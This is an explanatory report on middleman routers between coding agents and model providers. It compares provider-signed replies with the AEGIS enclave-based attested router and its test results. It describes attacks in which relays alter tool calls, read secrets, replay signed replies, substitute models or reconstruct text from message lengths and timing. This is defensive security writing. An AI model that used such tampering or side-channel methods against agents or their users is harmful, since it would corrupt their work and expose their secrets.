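No major provider was known to sign tool calls as of October 2026. Liu and colleagues found none in April, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, rewritten in October, still said providers had yet to deliver signing. That is the latest published statement, so a provider may have started since. Luo and colleagues say they reported the problem to affected agent makers, including Anthropic, and proposed a remedy.

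A few smaller services do sign their replies. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, every reply from its EigenAI service carries a signature over a network identifier, the model's name, the prompt and the output, which ties the answer to the question. But the signed values include no random number, so a router could answer a repeated prompt with an old signed reply. A free software package, *llm_sign*, checks signed replies in OpenAI's format using the certificate a provider already has for its website, but according to its documentation, not every service signs.

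*Feature Request*, a customer's post on OpenAI's forum, asks OpenAI and Anthropic to sign replies and encrypt prompts so that relays cannot alter or dilute what the models produce.

### How an attested router works

An attested router works without the provider's help. Xie and colleagues built one called AEGIS and published it in June 2026. It relies on an enclave, a region of a computer that the machine's operator can't read or modify. The hardware can produce an attestation, signed evidence of exactly which program the enclave is running.

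In AEGIS, the enclave contains only the software that handles prompts and replies. The operator's ordinary server still handles customer accounts, billing and the choice of provider account.

1. Before first use, the developer (or the developer's coding agent) reads the published source code, builds the program from it and records the program's fingerprint. The operator must also have signed this version and entered it in a public log.
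2. When a session starts, a checking program on the developer's computer sends the enclave a new random number. The attestation comes back with that number, the fingerprint of the running program and the fingerprint of the connection's certificate.
3. The checking program verifies the hardware's signature, compares the fingerprints and confirms that debugging is off. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
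4. If all the checks pass, it releases the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. The operator's server picks a provider account and gives the enclave its key. It can name a provider but can't supply an address, because the permitted addresses are part of the program that the developer checked.
6. The enclave forwards the request to the provider unchanged and returns the reply unchanged, piece by piece. The operator's server receives token counts for billing, but no text.

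The checks happen before the developer sends anything, so a failed check can't expose a prompt. The connection also protects each piece of a streamed reply as it arrives, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a final signature.

### What the AEGIS tests showed

All four classes of attack succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The researchers recorded the traffic crossing the operator's server and found only encrypted data. They were testing their own system, but the result doesn't depend on recognising malicious commands.

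The part of AEGIS that handles the text is 851 lines of code. A broader count gives 1,236 lines for AEGIS and 10,434 for the nearest open-source alternative. A short program is easier to check, and the researchers tested this by planting ten faults in a small version of the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Neither raised a false alarm on the clean version.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. An ordinary router running the same code added 3.7, so the protection itself accounted for about 2 milliseconds. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request. Coding agents send much more than a short question. At roughly four bytes per token, the exchanges in Fu and colleagues' experiment would come to between 75 and 315 kilobytes, so a typical delay would probably be between 5.7 and 52 milliseconds. By comparison, the model calls in the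 AEGIS tests took about a second.

### What an attested router leaves exposed

AEGIS delivers the provider's reply unchanged, even if it contains a harmful tool call caused by a dishonest provider or a model error. It also delivers the developer's password to the provider in readable form, so it wouldn't have prevented the thefts that Dragos found at providers.

The protection also ends at the first destination that isn't attested. The researchers tested three services, including OpenRouter, which can read the text when it arrives. A small relay that buys from an unattested wholesaler could therefore run its enclave correctly and still expose its customers' text. Xie and colleagues suggest accepting only attested routers as the next step in a chain, but their prototype doesn't do this.

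The developer also has to trust the hardware. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and the researchers exclude side-channel attacks from their analysis. In these attacks, someone infers protected data from physical effects or the processor's behavior. Other researchers have used them to break several kinds of enclave.

The operator can still see the length and timing of messages. In a streamed reply, the sizes of the encrypted pieces follow the lengths of the words, and researchers have reconstructed text from such patterns. A router's operator is well placed to try this because it sees every connection and can use its own accounts to collect examples. Padding the pieces to a uniform size would help, but AEGIS doesn't yet do this.

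Finally, attestation proves which program is running but doesn't prove that the program is safe. Someone has to review the code, and repeat the review whenever the protected part changes. The two faults that Codex missed show that an automated review isn't enough on its own. Most users will probably rely on someone else's review, and the public log at least prevents the operator from quietly showing them a different version of the code.

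### Attested services already on offer

Xie and colleagues, who propose a competing design, name OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala as existing attested gateways. They say these gateways run larger programs that transform the text, and that customers can check them only after sending their prompts. They acknowledge that OpenGradient's gateway, the one they compare with their own code, supports more providers and issues signed receipts that a customer can check later.

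Phala's break-in shows why it matters to check the evidence before sending a request. The server was running without its full protections, so software that required valid evidence first might have refused to send anything. But the affected requests came through OpenRouter, so the customers' own software had no direct connection to the server and could not make that check.

Other services attest the entire system that runs a model. This protects the prompt even while the model processes it, but customers can use only the models that the service hosts.

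### What each remedy would require

| | Signed responses | Attested router |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Signs each reply and publishes its key | Changes nothing |
| Router operator | Passes on signatures and leaves tool calls intact | Moves text handling into an enclave and publishes the code |
| User | Runs a checking program, or an agent with one built in | Runs a checking program and relies on a review of the code |
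| Altered tool calls | Detected, however many routers are on the path | Prevented as far as the first unattested destination |
| Secrets in requests | Readable by the router, unless the provider also supports encryption | Hidden from the operator, apart from what lengths and timing reveal |
| Remaining risks | Altered prose, and harmful replies from the provider | Flaws in the hardware or code, and harmful replies from the provider |

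The technical change for providers is small. Luo and colleagues propose that providers add one line to the header of each reply and publish a key and a signing policy at a fixed address on their websites. Agents that don't recognise the line would ignore it, so a provider could start signing replies without waiting for everyone else. Providers would benefit because customers could no longer mistake a router's changes for the model's work. But signing would also make unauthorised relays safer to use, which providers may not want.

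Router operators would give up more by adopting AEGIS, because they could no longer log prompts, convert formats, filter text or reuse stored answers, and some customers pay for those functions. An honest operator might accept this to attract customers with confidential work, but a relay that profits from selling logs or substituting models has no reason to. Xie and colleagues note that customers can't distinguish an honest router that lacks attestation from a dishonest one.

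*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that a workable defence must suit the incentives of users, routers and providers. It proposes introducing existing cryptographic tools in stages, each of which immediately benefits whoever adopts it, and describes a prototype that works with LiteLLM. A company that runs its own LiteLLM gateway is a plausible early adopter because it controls both the gateway and its developers' computers.
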